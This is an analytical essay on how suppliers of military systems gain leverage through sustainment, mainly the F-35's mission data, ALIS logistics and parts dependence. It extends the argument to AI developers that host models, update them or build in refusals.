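# Software updates, support and supplier leverage over deployed military systems

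## What a deployed force keeps needing from its suppliers

Armed forces buy most of their equipment from companies, and they keep buying after delivery because a fighter jet, a warship or an AI model continues to need some mix of parts, repairs, new software, fresh data and people who understand it. Militaries call this sustainment. A supplier is the company or government programme that provides a system and its sustainment; for an AI model, this is the AI developer. The client is the state or armed force that operates the system. A supplier can also withhold or alter sustainment, and the question is how much power that gives it over the client's forces.

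Sustainment can easily cost more than the original purchase. *The Right to Repair for the United States Military*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO, puts maintenance and repair at up to 70% of a weapon programme's total cost. For business software, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that 60 to 80% of lifetime cost comes after the initial development, though the works behind it date from 1980 to 2002. But cost is a poor guide to dependence, because an expensive jet can be grounded for want of a cheap cable.

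### What has to keep arriving

Software updates fix faults, close security holes and add functions. If they stop, the installed version still works at first, but problems build as attackers find holes that nobody closes and the systems it exchanges data with move to newer versions.

Threat data describes enemy radars, missiles and jammers so that a system can recognise what its sensors detect. Losing support has no immediate effect here either, but the data becomes outdated as the enemy changes its equipment, which may happen slowly in peacetime and quickly in a war.

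Running services, such as a satellite link or an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers, are different because the supplier has to provide them continuously. If the supplier switches one off, the client loses it the same day. Militaries already depend heavily on this kind of service for communications. *Europe and Defence*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes most European militaries as relying heavily on the United States for communications support in any serious conflict.

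A client that can't get spare parts from its supplier uses up its stock and then takes parts from its own fleet. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example from the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. The aircraft's maintainers have tried for over a decade, without success, to buy the rights to the design data for certain radio-frequency cables. As a result, only one vendor can make the cables, and the maintainers strip them from grounded aircraft. This keeps some jets flying but leaves others without parts, and it adds a good deal of work.

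The need for suppliers' expert staff is easy to overlook until something breaks. When a hydraulic motor failed in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship, a small US Navy warship, the Navy had a private repair firm ready to replace it. The firm would not complete the job without the manufacturer present, and the Navy waited two and a half weeks. Shipyard officials told GAO that this was a quick turnaround.

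The problems with the cables and the crane both arose from missing technical data or missing rights to use it. GAO uses the term "vendor lock" when a programme never bought the data or the rights and so must return to the original manufacturer or main contractor for upkeep. All five weapon programmes in the report had this problem. The auditors chose programmes with known data-rights trouble, so the result gives little indication of how common vendor lock is, but it does show that it happens even in the richest military in the world, with suppliers that have no quarrel with their client.

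### Stopping, degrading and changing a system

A supplier that wanted to use its position could do three different things: stop the system, degrade it, or change how it behaves.

Stopping means that the system no longer works at all. The most discussed method is the kill switch, a built-in means of disabling a system remotely and at once. European worries about one centred on the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly, though according to RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that aircraft has no such switch. A supplier can also stop a system by closing an account, letting a licence key expire or shutting down a server. These are ordinary administrative acts that need no planning at the design stage. They are in one respect harder to guard against than a kill switch, because a client might find malicious code by inspection and remove it, but would still need a server that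 belongs to someone else.

A supplier degrades a system by letting it get worse while it still runs. Parts come late, the threat data is from last year, and the engineer is busy elsewhere. Degrading a system is slow, and it is easier to deny than stopping it, because an overstretched supplier with no hostile intent also delivers parts late.

A supplier can change a system's behaviour mainly through software and data. The system still works, perhaps very well, but differently from before. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes two ways this can happen with an AI model. The developer can build the model to refuse certain kinds of request. It can also update the model, and even a beneficial update may alter the errors the model makes or whether it will perform some tasks. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it shows that these routes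 exist but not how much they matter. The danger is distinct because a client may not notice changed behaviour, whereas it knows when a system has stopped and usually notices when it degrades.

### Leverage, control and time

Leverage is bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold or worsen something the other side needs. Practical control is stronger, because whoever has it decides what a force can actually do, regardless of who legally commands it. The Stryker, a US Army armoured vehicle, shows the difference. The Army tried and failed to get unlimited data rights for the base vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the main contractor, without competition, for about $534 million. The contractor had leverage over the price, but it does not decide where Strykers go. It would have had practical control if it could have stopped the Army from using them in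 a particular war.

Which of the two a supplier has depends heavily on time. Endurance is how long a system stays useful for its task after the supplier's support stops. Replacement time is how long the client needs to get the same task done without that supplier. The client is exposed whenever replacement time is longer than endurance, and the gap lasts for the difference between them. A force with three months of spares that needs nine months to find another source faces six months without the capability. With a year of spares, it would find another source before running out, and the same cut-off would be a nuisance.

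Both numbers depend on the task as well as the machine. A jet with stale threat data may be good enough to patrol its own country's airspace but useless against modern air defences. The calculation also holds only if the client starts looking for a replacement on the day support ends. A client that starts earlier has a shorter gap, which is much of the argument for maintaining ties with a second supplier.

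Manufacturers already do this calculation. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of Ford's suppliers that compares "time to survive", the longest the company can run without loss after one supplier fails, with "time to recover", the time until that supplier is fully working again. (Endurance is a looser measure than time to survive, since a force can fight on with a worse system.) Of 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 could fail without affecting car production, while the failure of any of 408 others would have had a very high effect. Some of the worst exposures were to suppliers that Ford did not consider strategic, or to parts on which it spent little. For many suppliers, the time to survive was under a week.

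The method ignores why a supplier fails, because a flood and a fire call for much the same response. This reasoning applies only partly to armed forces, because floods come at random, while a supplier that wants a concession can wait until stocks are low or a war has begun. Average endurance will then overstate how long the client can hold out.

### The hold-up problem

Economists use the term "hold-up problem" for what happens when a deal becomes costly for one side to leave, and the standard account owes much to Oliver Williamson. Williamson (2009) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that a buyer may begin with many bidders. Buyer and seller then make investments that are worth much less outside the relationship, such as special tools, trained staff and procedures built around one product. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, only a few bidders remain,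 or just one. In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, his fellow laureate Oliver Hart uses the example of a coal mine. Any power company could build a plant beside the mine, so the companies compete at first, but this changes once one of them has built there.

Suppose a client pays 1,000 for a period of support, a rival would do the same work for the same price, and switching would cost 100 in retraining, testing and new connections. The supplier can raise its price to nearly 1,100 without improving its service, because staying would still cost the client less than leaving.

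For an armed force, the switching cost also includes going without the capability if its endurance runs out before a replacement is ready. If the client would pay 400 to avoid six months without the capability, the most the supplier can demand rises from 100 to 500. In wartime, it is hard to put a figure on that gap. The supplier could also demand a restriction on how the client uses the system or, if a government backs the supplier, a political concession.

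A good contract helps less than one might expect. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a publisher that rents a printing press. The press owner can push up the rent by alleging breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, which are difficult to disprove in court. The owner can also threaten to remove the press. Although that would be illegal, the threat is credible because a newspaper loses heavily in the days before a judge acts. The economists observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not. One possible reason they gave is that book publishers can wait.

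The supplier faces limits too. Williamson calls the relationship a "bilateral dependency" because the seller has also made investments that it cannot easily use elsewhere, and Klein and colleagues stress that a seller known for exploiting clients loses future business. So the 100 in the example is the most the supplier can get, and the actual figure may be far lower.

The theory also implies that a client should bargain while it still has several bidders, and the Stryker programme supports this. When the Army chose a contractor to fit a new medium-calibre gun to the vehicle, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it got a comprehensive set of technical data for the gun and its integration. By then it had long since lost the chance to bargain with several bidders over the base vehicle, and it still pays that vehicle's sole supplier.

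### Weights, inference and updates

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the copy does not wear out. After five years, the model still gives the same kind of answers, but its information about the world is five years old and an opponent may have something better.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, and each request uses computing power. In vendor-hosted inference, the model runs on computers the AI developer controls. The client sends in text or images and gets answers back, but never has the model's weights. Alternatively, the client can hold a copy of the weights on its own computers, which may be air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. Vendor-hosted inference lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the service running,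 while a client with its own copy can keep using the model as long as it has the machines and staff to run it.

An update may change the model's weights, or only the instructions and filters that the developer places around them. With vendor-hosted inference, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can make either change without the client doing anything. The usual protection is version pinning, in which the client keeps using a chosen version until it decides to change. When the developer hosts the model, pinning works only while the developer keeps offering the old version.

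Wei and Shu regard reliance on AI inference that outsiders control as a new class of dependency. The risk of losing access does not seem very new, since forces have long relied on other people's satellites. The newer risk seems to be that a supplier could alter the substance of the advice a commander receives, which a satellite operator could not do.

### What armed forces use large models for

Most of the visible use is office work. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 and now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher official figure from the same week, and the two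 are hard to reconcile. Staff have used the portal to build about 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with the help of a model, and officials plan to put the strongest models on the secret and top-secret networks too. Losing the portal would slow down a lot of paperwork, but losing one of its three suppliers would matter less.

The Maven Smart System, a data and AI platform from Palantir, is closer to combat. It grew out of a project to turn huge volumes of sensor data into usable intelligence. More than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The consolidation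 is convenient, but it makes Maven slower to replace, since the Pentagon could have fallen back on the retired systems. The Pentagon already has to replace AI models in practice, and in September 2026 it expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Three views of the supplier's power

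One view is that a supplier controls a force in practice if it can ruin the force's ability to fight within weeks or months, whoever gives the orders. Others hold that dependence gives the supplier leverage but not control, because the client can carry on for a while, look for other suppliers and make a cut-off damaging for the supplier. A third view, specific to AI, is that a developer should keep some control over what armed forces do with its models, because it may be able to prevent misuse or failures that the client would not.

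## The case that withholding support amounts to control

People who equate dependence with control usually start with the F-35. In March 2025, soon after Washington cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the jets had a kill switch. The Belgian and Swiss authorities and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, rejected the idea. *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, argues that Washington does not need a switch because ending support would have the same effect a little later.

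A government that buys F-35s has legal command of them. But what the jets can do in a given month depends on threat data from American laboratories, a logistics network whose central computer is in Texas, spare parts from a common pool, and repairs that only certain depots can carry out. If the supplier withholds all this support for a war and the fleet can't last until the buyer finds another source, the supplier has in effect decided that the buyer won't fight that war.

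The supplier may not have to withhold support to gain control. A defence minister who expects the jets to deteriorate without American help has a strong reason to consult Washington before using them. On this view, the supplier has control even if it never cuts off support. The claim is hard to test because a client that has quietly given way looks much like one that agreed all along. The steps in the mechanism are easier to examine because American auditors and testers have reviewed most of them.

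### Building and loading a mission data file

The F-35 identifies much of what it detects by comparing the signals its sensors pick up with a stored library of enemy radars and other emitters. The library is part of the mission data file, which also supports the jet's communications and records which enemy emitters are where.

Making a mission data file takes intelligence staff as well as engineers. Naval Aviation News (2025) described the team behind one American file as intelligence experts, engineers, testers and data analysts from the Navy and the Air Force, along with civilian contractors. Testers ran the file in a laboratory, and a specialist handled its encryption and packaging. The finished file reaches squadrons through the jet's logistics network. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (March 2020) explained that pilots then load mission data from a portable memory device they call the "brick".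 After the flight, the brick holds data from the mission, including sensor recordings that analysts can use to improve the threat library.

A US Air Force unit, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, programs, tests and delivers these files for most foreign buyers. According to the unit's official page, quoted by TWZ, eleven countries, including Britain, Australia, Italy, Japan and Israel, pay the whole cost of this work. US policy, according to the same page, does not allow them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory and renewed the request in 2006. According to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, Washington refused in 2009 on the assumption that partners would trust it to act in good faith.

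The clients fund the work but control neither the laboratory nor the rules for using it. A client that lost access would have to build and staff its own laboratory and gather its own intelligence on enemy radars. Because the files are encrypted, it would probably also need American help to load its own files onto the jet. According to a comment in RUSI's *Will Lockheed’s F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025), "a lot of F-35 customers" are in this position.

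### What the pilot loses as the file ages

A jet can still fly without updates, but its threat data becomes outdated as enemy radars change. Trimble reported in *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* that updating this data takes days or weeks after the F-35 detects a new radar signal, and that a system about to enter testing could cut this to hours. Faster updates would help every client that receives them, but they would also make a cut-off more harmful, because opponents who expect the F-35 to adapt within hours have reason to change their signals more often.

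The first loss is the ability to identify threats. A current file lets the jet do this while sending out very few signals of its own. If a radar is missing from the file's library, the jet may detect it but be unable to identify it. The pilot may then have to either guess what it is or transmit signals to find out, and transmitting helps the enemy find the jet.

The second loss is a reliable route into enemy territory. Before a mission, the planning system draws a path that keeps the risk of detection low, which pilots see as a "blue line". It calculates the path from the reach of each enemy air defence system, the jet's stealth and jamming abilities, the range of its sensors and weapons, and its tactics with other aircraft. Stealth shortens the distance at which radar can detect the jet but doesn't make it invisible, so much of its protection comes from where it flies. If the plan relies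 on last year's data about a missile battery, the blue line may run straight through the battery's range.

This is the best-supported part of the argument, but TWZ calls the degradation massive without giving a rate. The rate must vary with the opponent. A country that faces old, fixed radars could use the same file for a long time, while even a new file may be wrong against an enemy that has just changed its signals.

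### ALIS and its unfinished replacement

F-35 squadrons use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which includes both software and hardware, to plan missions, order parts, follow repair instructions and record maintenance. Older aircraft use several separate systems for these jobs. ALIS combines more than 65 applications on three levels: a server at each squadron, a server for each country, and one central unit. All F-35 data passes through the central unit, which Lockheed Martin owns.

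Besides handling paperwork, the squadron server tracks how much life remains in critical engine components and calculates each jet's stealth signature from its recorded damage and repairs, according to DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's office for operational testing. A squadron without the server would know less about which engines are safe and which jets radar would detect soonest.

ALIS can also keep a working aircraft on the ground. Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that shows, among other things, how long the part may stay in use. Under F-35 policy, a jet is cleared to fly only when ALIS holds a complete set of these records. If one is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the jet should not fly, even when the maintainers know that the part is sound. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018 came without the required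 records. At another location, jets lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours, while the squadron waited for answers to ALIS-related requests, mostly about records. Users send these requests to the contractor, and an answer can take months.

But a commander can overrule ALIS. Users at all five bases GAO visited said squadron leaders may decide to fly a jet with faulty records, and one commander said he would do so in wartime and accept the risk. The barrier to flying is a safety rule, and a client fighting for its survival would break it. It would then have to track worn parts by hand, with a growing chance of missing one about to fail.

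Contractor staff also keep ALIS running. At one Air Force location, about eight contractor employees supported each squadron server, and the service had concluded that it needed more. The Marine Corps had planned to use only its own people but found it too hard to train and keep them.

The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a cloud-based system, the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. So far, mainly the hardware has changed. In February 2024, squadrons were receiving ODIN computers that still ran ALIS software. In March 2026, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* still urged the programme to correct security faults in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN. ODIN also keeps the same division into squadron, country and central levels, so it doesn't remove the dependence.

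### The 30-day figure

According to Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016), the Pentagon told GAO that the F-35 fleet should be able to operate for up to 30 days without a connection to ALIS, with maintainers tracking their work offline. A Lockheed Martin vice president gave about the same figure for a single squadron. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) had warned that ALIS had no backup for its upper levels, so the failure of one server could take the entire fleet offline. The head of the F-35 programme, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, denied that a lost connection could ground the jets. POGO's *F-35 Chief* noted that he had called ALIS "the brains and blood" of the weapon system the summer before.

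By Lockheed Martin's account, thirty days is how long a squadron can work alone and store its data before it reconnects to the national server. Nothing in that account suggests that a jet stops working on day 31. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the Air Force's logistics and procurement command at the time, compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. She said she could fuel a jet, fly it and replace a part if she had a spare, but at some point she had to record it in ALIS, or the supply chain wouldn't send another.

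The figure therefore applies only if the connection comes back and suppliers are still willing to help. In a political cut-off, neither would be true. The client could then last less than 30 days or much longer, depending mainly on its stock of parts.

The number was not based on testing either. In 2018 GAO recommended that the programme fly the F-35 without ALIS for extended periods in various scenarios. The Pentagon agreed, but as of December 2019 it still had not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly disconnected. In a formal test in August 2023, one unit took its unclassified squadron server offline and maintained four F-35As with rugged laptops for six flying days. It then needed three more flying days to reconcile its records. The unit had time to prepare, and its classified server stayed on. Maintainers found Lockheed Martin's instructions for working offline useful but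 incomplete, and DOT&E asked for further tests under harder conditions. The result supports the claim that jets can fly without ALIS for about a week, but provides very little evidence about whether they could do so for a month.

### Parts, depots and missing technical data

F-35 operators share most of their support, including spare parts, repair depots and training. This saves money, because a small air force doesn't need to hold a full set of rare components, but it also means that few operators could keep their jets flying alone. In 2012 the programme decided that parts would belong to the US government until they were installed on an aircraft, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). A country that owns its jets may therefore have pooled spares on its own soil that are American property. In a crisis it could presumably seize those spares, but not the ones that had yet to be delivered.

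The Pentagon doesn't know how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are. This weakens the claim that the supplier can ration support precisely, although stopping shipments to a country wouldn't require a good inventory.

Repairs are harder to improvise than spare parts. Many components, especially those that hold critical electronics, are sealed for export-control reasons and have to go back to designated facilities for repair. According to TWZ, the countries that fly the jets don't know how to repair these components. The stealth coating also needs special facilities and equipment. Stripping grounded jets for parts helps only until every copy of a component has failed.

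A shortage of just a few parts can keep jets from flying their missions. In 2025 Lockheed Martin studied its supply chain and found enough capacity to meet demand for 95% of F-35 parts, but a gap for 2%, or 48 parts. The canopy, the transparent cover over the cockpit, is in constrained supply and is among the most common reasons a jet can't fly its missions. A cut-off would create such a gap for every part the client can't make or buy elsewhere.

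The buyers also never obtained much of the technical data they would need to maintain the jet themselves. In 2014 GAO recommended a long-term plan for the jet's intellectual property, and the Pentagon agreed but has yet to finish one. In 2023 programme officials said many projects to let military maintainers do more of the work had never begun, because the data cost too much or talks with vendors dragged on. In 2025 GAO reported that maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help. By March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made on the F-35 since 2014.

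The client in these examples is the United States, which paid for most of the aircraft's development and has more bargaining power than any other buyer. But officials in the F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme, told GAO that the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations". Between 2020 and 2023 the office paid Lockheed Martin over $55 million in fees tied to the share of jets fit for every mission. Based on the actual rates, the company would have earned an estimated $30 million. The rest came from adjustments that the contract allowed for problems outside the company's control. These adjustments appeared valid to GAO. As with the Stryker, this leverage is over money, not control. Those who hold the stronger view see it as evidence of how little a smaller client could do if both the company and Washington were against it.

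### Readiness with support in place

GAO reported in June 2026 that the US fleet's mission capable rate, the share of time in which a jet can perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. The full mission capable rate, the share of time in which a jet can perform all of its missions, fell from 38% to 25%. Over the same period, the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800.

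No supplier was withholding support from these jets, which had ALIS, current mission data, contractor staff and access to the parts pool. The figures therefore show how fragile the fleet is with support in place, but not how quickly it would decline if that support were withdrawn. Citing the 25% as the effect of dependence on a hostile supplier is a misreading.

Late software also caused part of the fall. Air Force officials told GAO that in 2025 the programme had accepted new jets that could not perform missions because of it. According to DOT&E, 158 F-35s with new onboard computers, called TR-3, had been delivered by September 2025, and none of those in US service was ready for combat. Removing all 158 from a US fleet of 812, and assuming that none counted as fully capable, raises the rate to about 31% at most, which is still low.

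The figures can be used to estimate the condition of a client's fleet when a cut-off begins. At the American rates, a client with 40 jets would have about 18 able to perform at least one of their missions on an average day, and 10 able to perform all of them. Its supply chain would already have been short of parts, so it would have less to draw on than an air force with most of its jets in good order and full stocks of spares. Partner air forces may do better or worse, since the rates cover only US aircraft.

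The US services have kept deploying the F-35 around the world with only a quarter of the fleet fully capable, so a jet that falls short of the full standard is evidently still useful. A client whose jets had lost some functions might also find them good enough for its task.

The programme plans to raise the rates to 80% and 65% by 2030, for about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. Officials expect performance to get worse before it improves. The plan covers spare parts, repair capacity and maintenance methods, but GAO found that it does not address access to technical data. Even if the plan succeeds, clients would remain roughly as dependent as they are now, though with more working jets.

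### The data that ALIS sent back

ALIS also carries information from the client to the supplier. Partners worried that the data flowing to the United States and to Lockheed Martin could reveal when and where their F-35s were flying. Citing Pentagon documents, Insinna (2019) reported in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* that at least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. The documents did not name the countries, and the programme's head at the time, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said that no partner had ever told him this.

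In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to develop a filter that lets partners control what data leaves their national systems. By mid-2019 Winter said the filter had reached the countries that already had aircraft and that some had begun using it.

The dispute was about privacy, but it also bears on leverage. A supplier that can see a client's flight hours, repairs and part orders can estimate how long the client's stocks will last, and so when a threat would hurt most. The filter can only partly limit this, because a client that wants a new part still has to ask for it. The partners also used leverage of their own, getting the system changed because the programme wanted to keep them. The change gave them more control over their data but no new source of mission files or parts.

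### The exception for Israel

Israel got much more. TWZ describes it as the only operator with a deal to fly its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software on them and carry out depot-level maintenance entirely by itself. It also has its own test aircraft to support this work. Israel therefore has most of what other clients would lack if support were cut off.

Even Israel is not fully independent. It still needs parts from abroad, although it seems to have some additional access to them. It is also listed among the countries that pay for the Partner Support Complex, so it may rely on the American laboratory for at least some of its mission data. It is unclear how the two arrangements fit together.

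Israel's exception supports the case for control in one respect. If an F-35 can work outside ALIS, with foreign software and depots, then other clients' dependence must come at least partly from the terms on which the United States sold them the aircraft, not just from engineering. A sceptic can answer that clients accepted those terms because independence is expensive, and that Israel had an unusual need for it and the industry to support it. Both arguments can be right, and either way a client that wants terms like Israel's probably has to negotiate them before it buys.

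### Extending the argument to AI models

Wei and Shu make a similar argument about military AI. They use "decision sovereignty" to mean a state's authority over six parts of a decision that involves an AI model: which outputs may inform which actions, the routing of tasks among models and reviewers, the choice of version, the limits on use, the records, and the final approval. By this definition, a state whose officer approves every action has still lost some of its authority if a supplier has determined which options reach that officer.

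They then set out five pathways by which a supplier can shape military decisions without any formal command.

The first, policy injection, covers restrictions in the terms of service and refusals built into the model. A refusal that is routine in an office can remove an option from a military plan. For the F-35, the American ban on independent testing is only a weak parallel. It restricts what a client may do with mission data, but the aircraft doesn't refuse a target because its manufacturer disapproves of the mission. In this respect, an AI developer could have more influence than Lockheed Martin.

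Version drift, the change in behaviour that updates bring, harms clients most when they have no firm right to keep or restore an old version. The F-35 shows that such drift can happen without ill will. During fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on a new version of the jet's software, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Six were in the most serious category. For the TR-3 jets, the programme disabled some combat functions that older aircraft already had, to make the software stable enough for delivery.

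The F-35 argument applies most closely to the developer's power to withdraw access. The developer can suspend, narrow or delay access, or raise its price. An institution that has built its work around one family of models therefore faces the same hold-up problem.

Audit asymmetry arises when a client sees a model's behaviour only through the developer's documents and the outputs it receives. The client may then be unable to find out why the model left something out or refused a request at a critical moment. F-35 squadrons have had a milder form of this asymmetry, because only the contractor had an overview of problem reports across squadrons. Users told GAO that they could not search other squadrons' reports, so they sent in questions that the contractor might already have answered for someone else.

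The last pathway is gradual adaptation to the supplier, which Wei and Shu call "normative drift through convenience". Staff and buyers get used to what the dominant model does well and stop asking for what it won't do. Something like this may have happened with F-35 contracts. The services had set minimum readiness rates, but the Joint Program Office agreed to tie Lockheed Martin's fees to lower targets, partly because the company would not have considered the services' minimums achievable. The current contract rewards the company if between 24% and 38% of jets lack the parts to perform all their missions, while the programme's goal is 15%.

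Some of the five pathways support a claim of control better than others. A developer that withdraws a model or makes it refuse a task directly affects what a force can do. Audit asymmetry and gradual adaptation strengthen whatever leverage the developer already has by making a client slower to notice a problem and less inclined to look for alternatives. Version drift could belong with either group, depending on whether the developer intended the change and whether the client can reverse it.

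Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often a refusal would change a military decision, or how much worse a staff would perform after losing its model. The parallels with the F-35 make the pathways more plausible but can't supply those estimates, because an aircraft and a language model fail in different ways. Unlike a jet without spare parts, a copy of a model's weights does not wear out, so the case for control is much weaker when the client holds a copy than when the vendor hosts the model.

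### Who holds the leverage

A larger weakness of the analogy is that much of the power over F-35 clients belongs to the US government, and Lockheed Martin could not use it alone.

| What a foreign client needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Mission data files | A US Air Force unit |
| Permission to test the files outside the United States | The US government |
| Spare parts not yet on an aircraft | The US government owns them, and Lockheed Martin manages the supply chain |
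| The central ALIS unit | Lockheed Martin |
| Technical data for repairs | Mainly Lockheed Martin, and Pratt & Whitney for the engine |

Lockheed Martin could cause problems for a client by working slowly or charging high prices. But if it wanted to stop an ally from fighting a war, it would have no mission data to withhold, and it would be interfering with property and agreements that belong to its most important customer, the US government. The US government, with the support of other partners, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019. The F-35 is therefore mainly evidence of what one state can do to another's forces.

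An AI developer can have more direct control over its product than Lockheed Martin has over the F-35. It trains the model, decides what the model refuses, issues the updates and may own or rent the computers the model runs on. But the best-known military client of American AI developers is the US government, which makes the laws they must follow and can punish them in ways that Belgium could never punish Lockheed Martin. A developer would control its own government's forces only if it could withhold support and withstand the government's response, and the F-35 offers no example of a company doing that. A foreign force that uses an American model is closer to the position of an F-35 client, except that either the developer or Washington might be able to cut it off.

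## The case that dependence falls short of control

People who hold this view accept most of what American auditors and testers have found about the F-35 but dispute that it shows the supplier controls the aircraft. Colonel Roeland Van Thienen, who directs Belgium's F-35 programme, said in Belga News Agency's *Belgium asserts sovereignty over F-35A deployment amid security concerns*, "We can operate the aircraft completely at our discretion." The chief of the Belgian Air Force agreed, while acknowledging that the jets rely on shared data and a global pool of parts. Similarly, a country that imports its oil would be in trouble if deliveries stopped, but the exporter doesn't decide how the oil is used.

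### What officials denied and conceded in March 2025

"There is no kill switch," the F-35 Joint Program Office said on 18 March, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025). The office added that it remained committed to giving all users the support they need, but that promise leaves open whether Washington could stop providing it.

Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said only that he had "no indication" that the Americans could disable the jets remotely. In the same interview, as TWZ reported, he said the programme depends on spare parts circulating between the countries that fly the aircraft. The defence minister, Theo Francken, called the White House button an "urban legend".

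The Swiss defence ministry went further, ruling out both remote control and any "blocking" of the jets through their electronics in a statement that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*. The ministry said Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. But it conceded that full independence from foreign manufacturers would mean developing every system and component at home, which it considered unrealistic.

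Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, said in written answers to parliament on 24 March that the Netherlands has operational sovereignty over its American weapons, but conceded that a block on spare parts would affect both their use and how long the forces could keep going (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2025). When a member of parliament asked how long Dutch stocks could cover a gap in support, Tuinman gave no figure and said that the ministry bases its stock levels on years of experience with its suppliers. His answer suggests that the ministry had not planned for a supplier that stops delivering.

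The officials denied that a remote switch exists, though several conceded the dependence on parts and data. The denials also rely on one another. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to the Belgian and Swiss statements, and Tuinman, when asked whether he could rule out a switch, pointed to the Joint Program Office. He also said that his ministry lacks the source code for some of its American weapons. Nobody has produced evidence of a switch, but the buyers' assurances are probably based more on trust than on inspection.

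### Slow losses and the power to direct

A supplier that withholds support can't choose a client's targets or recall jets already in the air. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) notes that neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the aircraft's operational controls, so a jet cut off from them can still fly. A client can therefore act before it faces the consequences of losing support.

The length of the delay is uncertain. Francken said that Belgian F-35s could operate independently for at least a month. According to the defence news site Army Recognition, he was counting on components from international pools as well as Belgium's own reserves, and a determined supplier might close those pools. The Swiss ministry's *Faktenblatt Air2030* (VBS, 2023) gives a longer figure of at least six months with the borders completely shut and no spare parts coming in. That figure covers protecting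 Swiss airspace and continuing training, a lighter task than attacking a defended country. It is also a forecast, because Switzerland had not yet received any F-35s.

Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects a faster decline. She told Breaking Defense that jets without support would "quickly be hobbled".

All three could be right about different wars. A client that expects a few weeks of fighting over its own territory may finish before the loss of support matters, so the supplier has little say. In a long war against modern air defences, the supplier can in effect decide when the client has to stop. That gives it a large part of practical control, even though it gives no orders.

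Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at RUSI, wrote that F-35 data and logistics are not a country's main problem if its targeting, long-range communications, reconnaissance and munitions all come from the United States. This is a good argument against the belief that cancelling the F-35 would make such a country independent. But it does little to support the claim that dependence falls short of control, because it implies that studying the F-35 alone understates the dependence.

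### Parts made in Europe

Tuinman has called the F-35 "truly a shared product", and production figures partly support this. Lockheed Martin's *Our Economic Impact in Europe* (2019) puts Europe's share at more than 25% of the value of every jet. Kris Peeters, a former Belgian deputy prime minister, gave a figure of about 30%, but he was counting components regardless of their value.

Britain makes about 15% of the value of each F-35, according to an official quoted by the think tank CEPA, though the UK Defence Journal calls the figure somewhat disputed. If it is roughly right, Britain makes more than half of Europe's share, and the rest of the continent makes little more than a tenth of the aircraft. Belgium's part is small. By mid-2022 its companies had earned about €700 million from a purchase priced at €3.6 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Why Belgium can't back out of its costly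 F-35 fighter jet deal*.

Futurism also quoted Tuinman as saying that the British make the engines and the Americans need them, but the American company Pratt & Whitney supplies the engine for every variant. Rolls-Royce makes the lift system that lets one variant, the F-35B, land vertically, as the EurAsian Times explains. But British firms also make the rear fuselage and the ejection seat, and an assembly line can't finish a jet without those.

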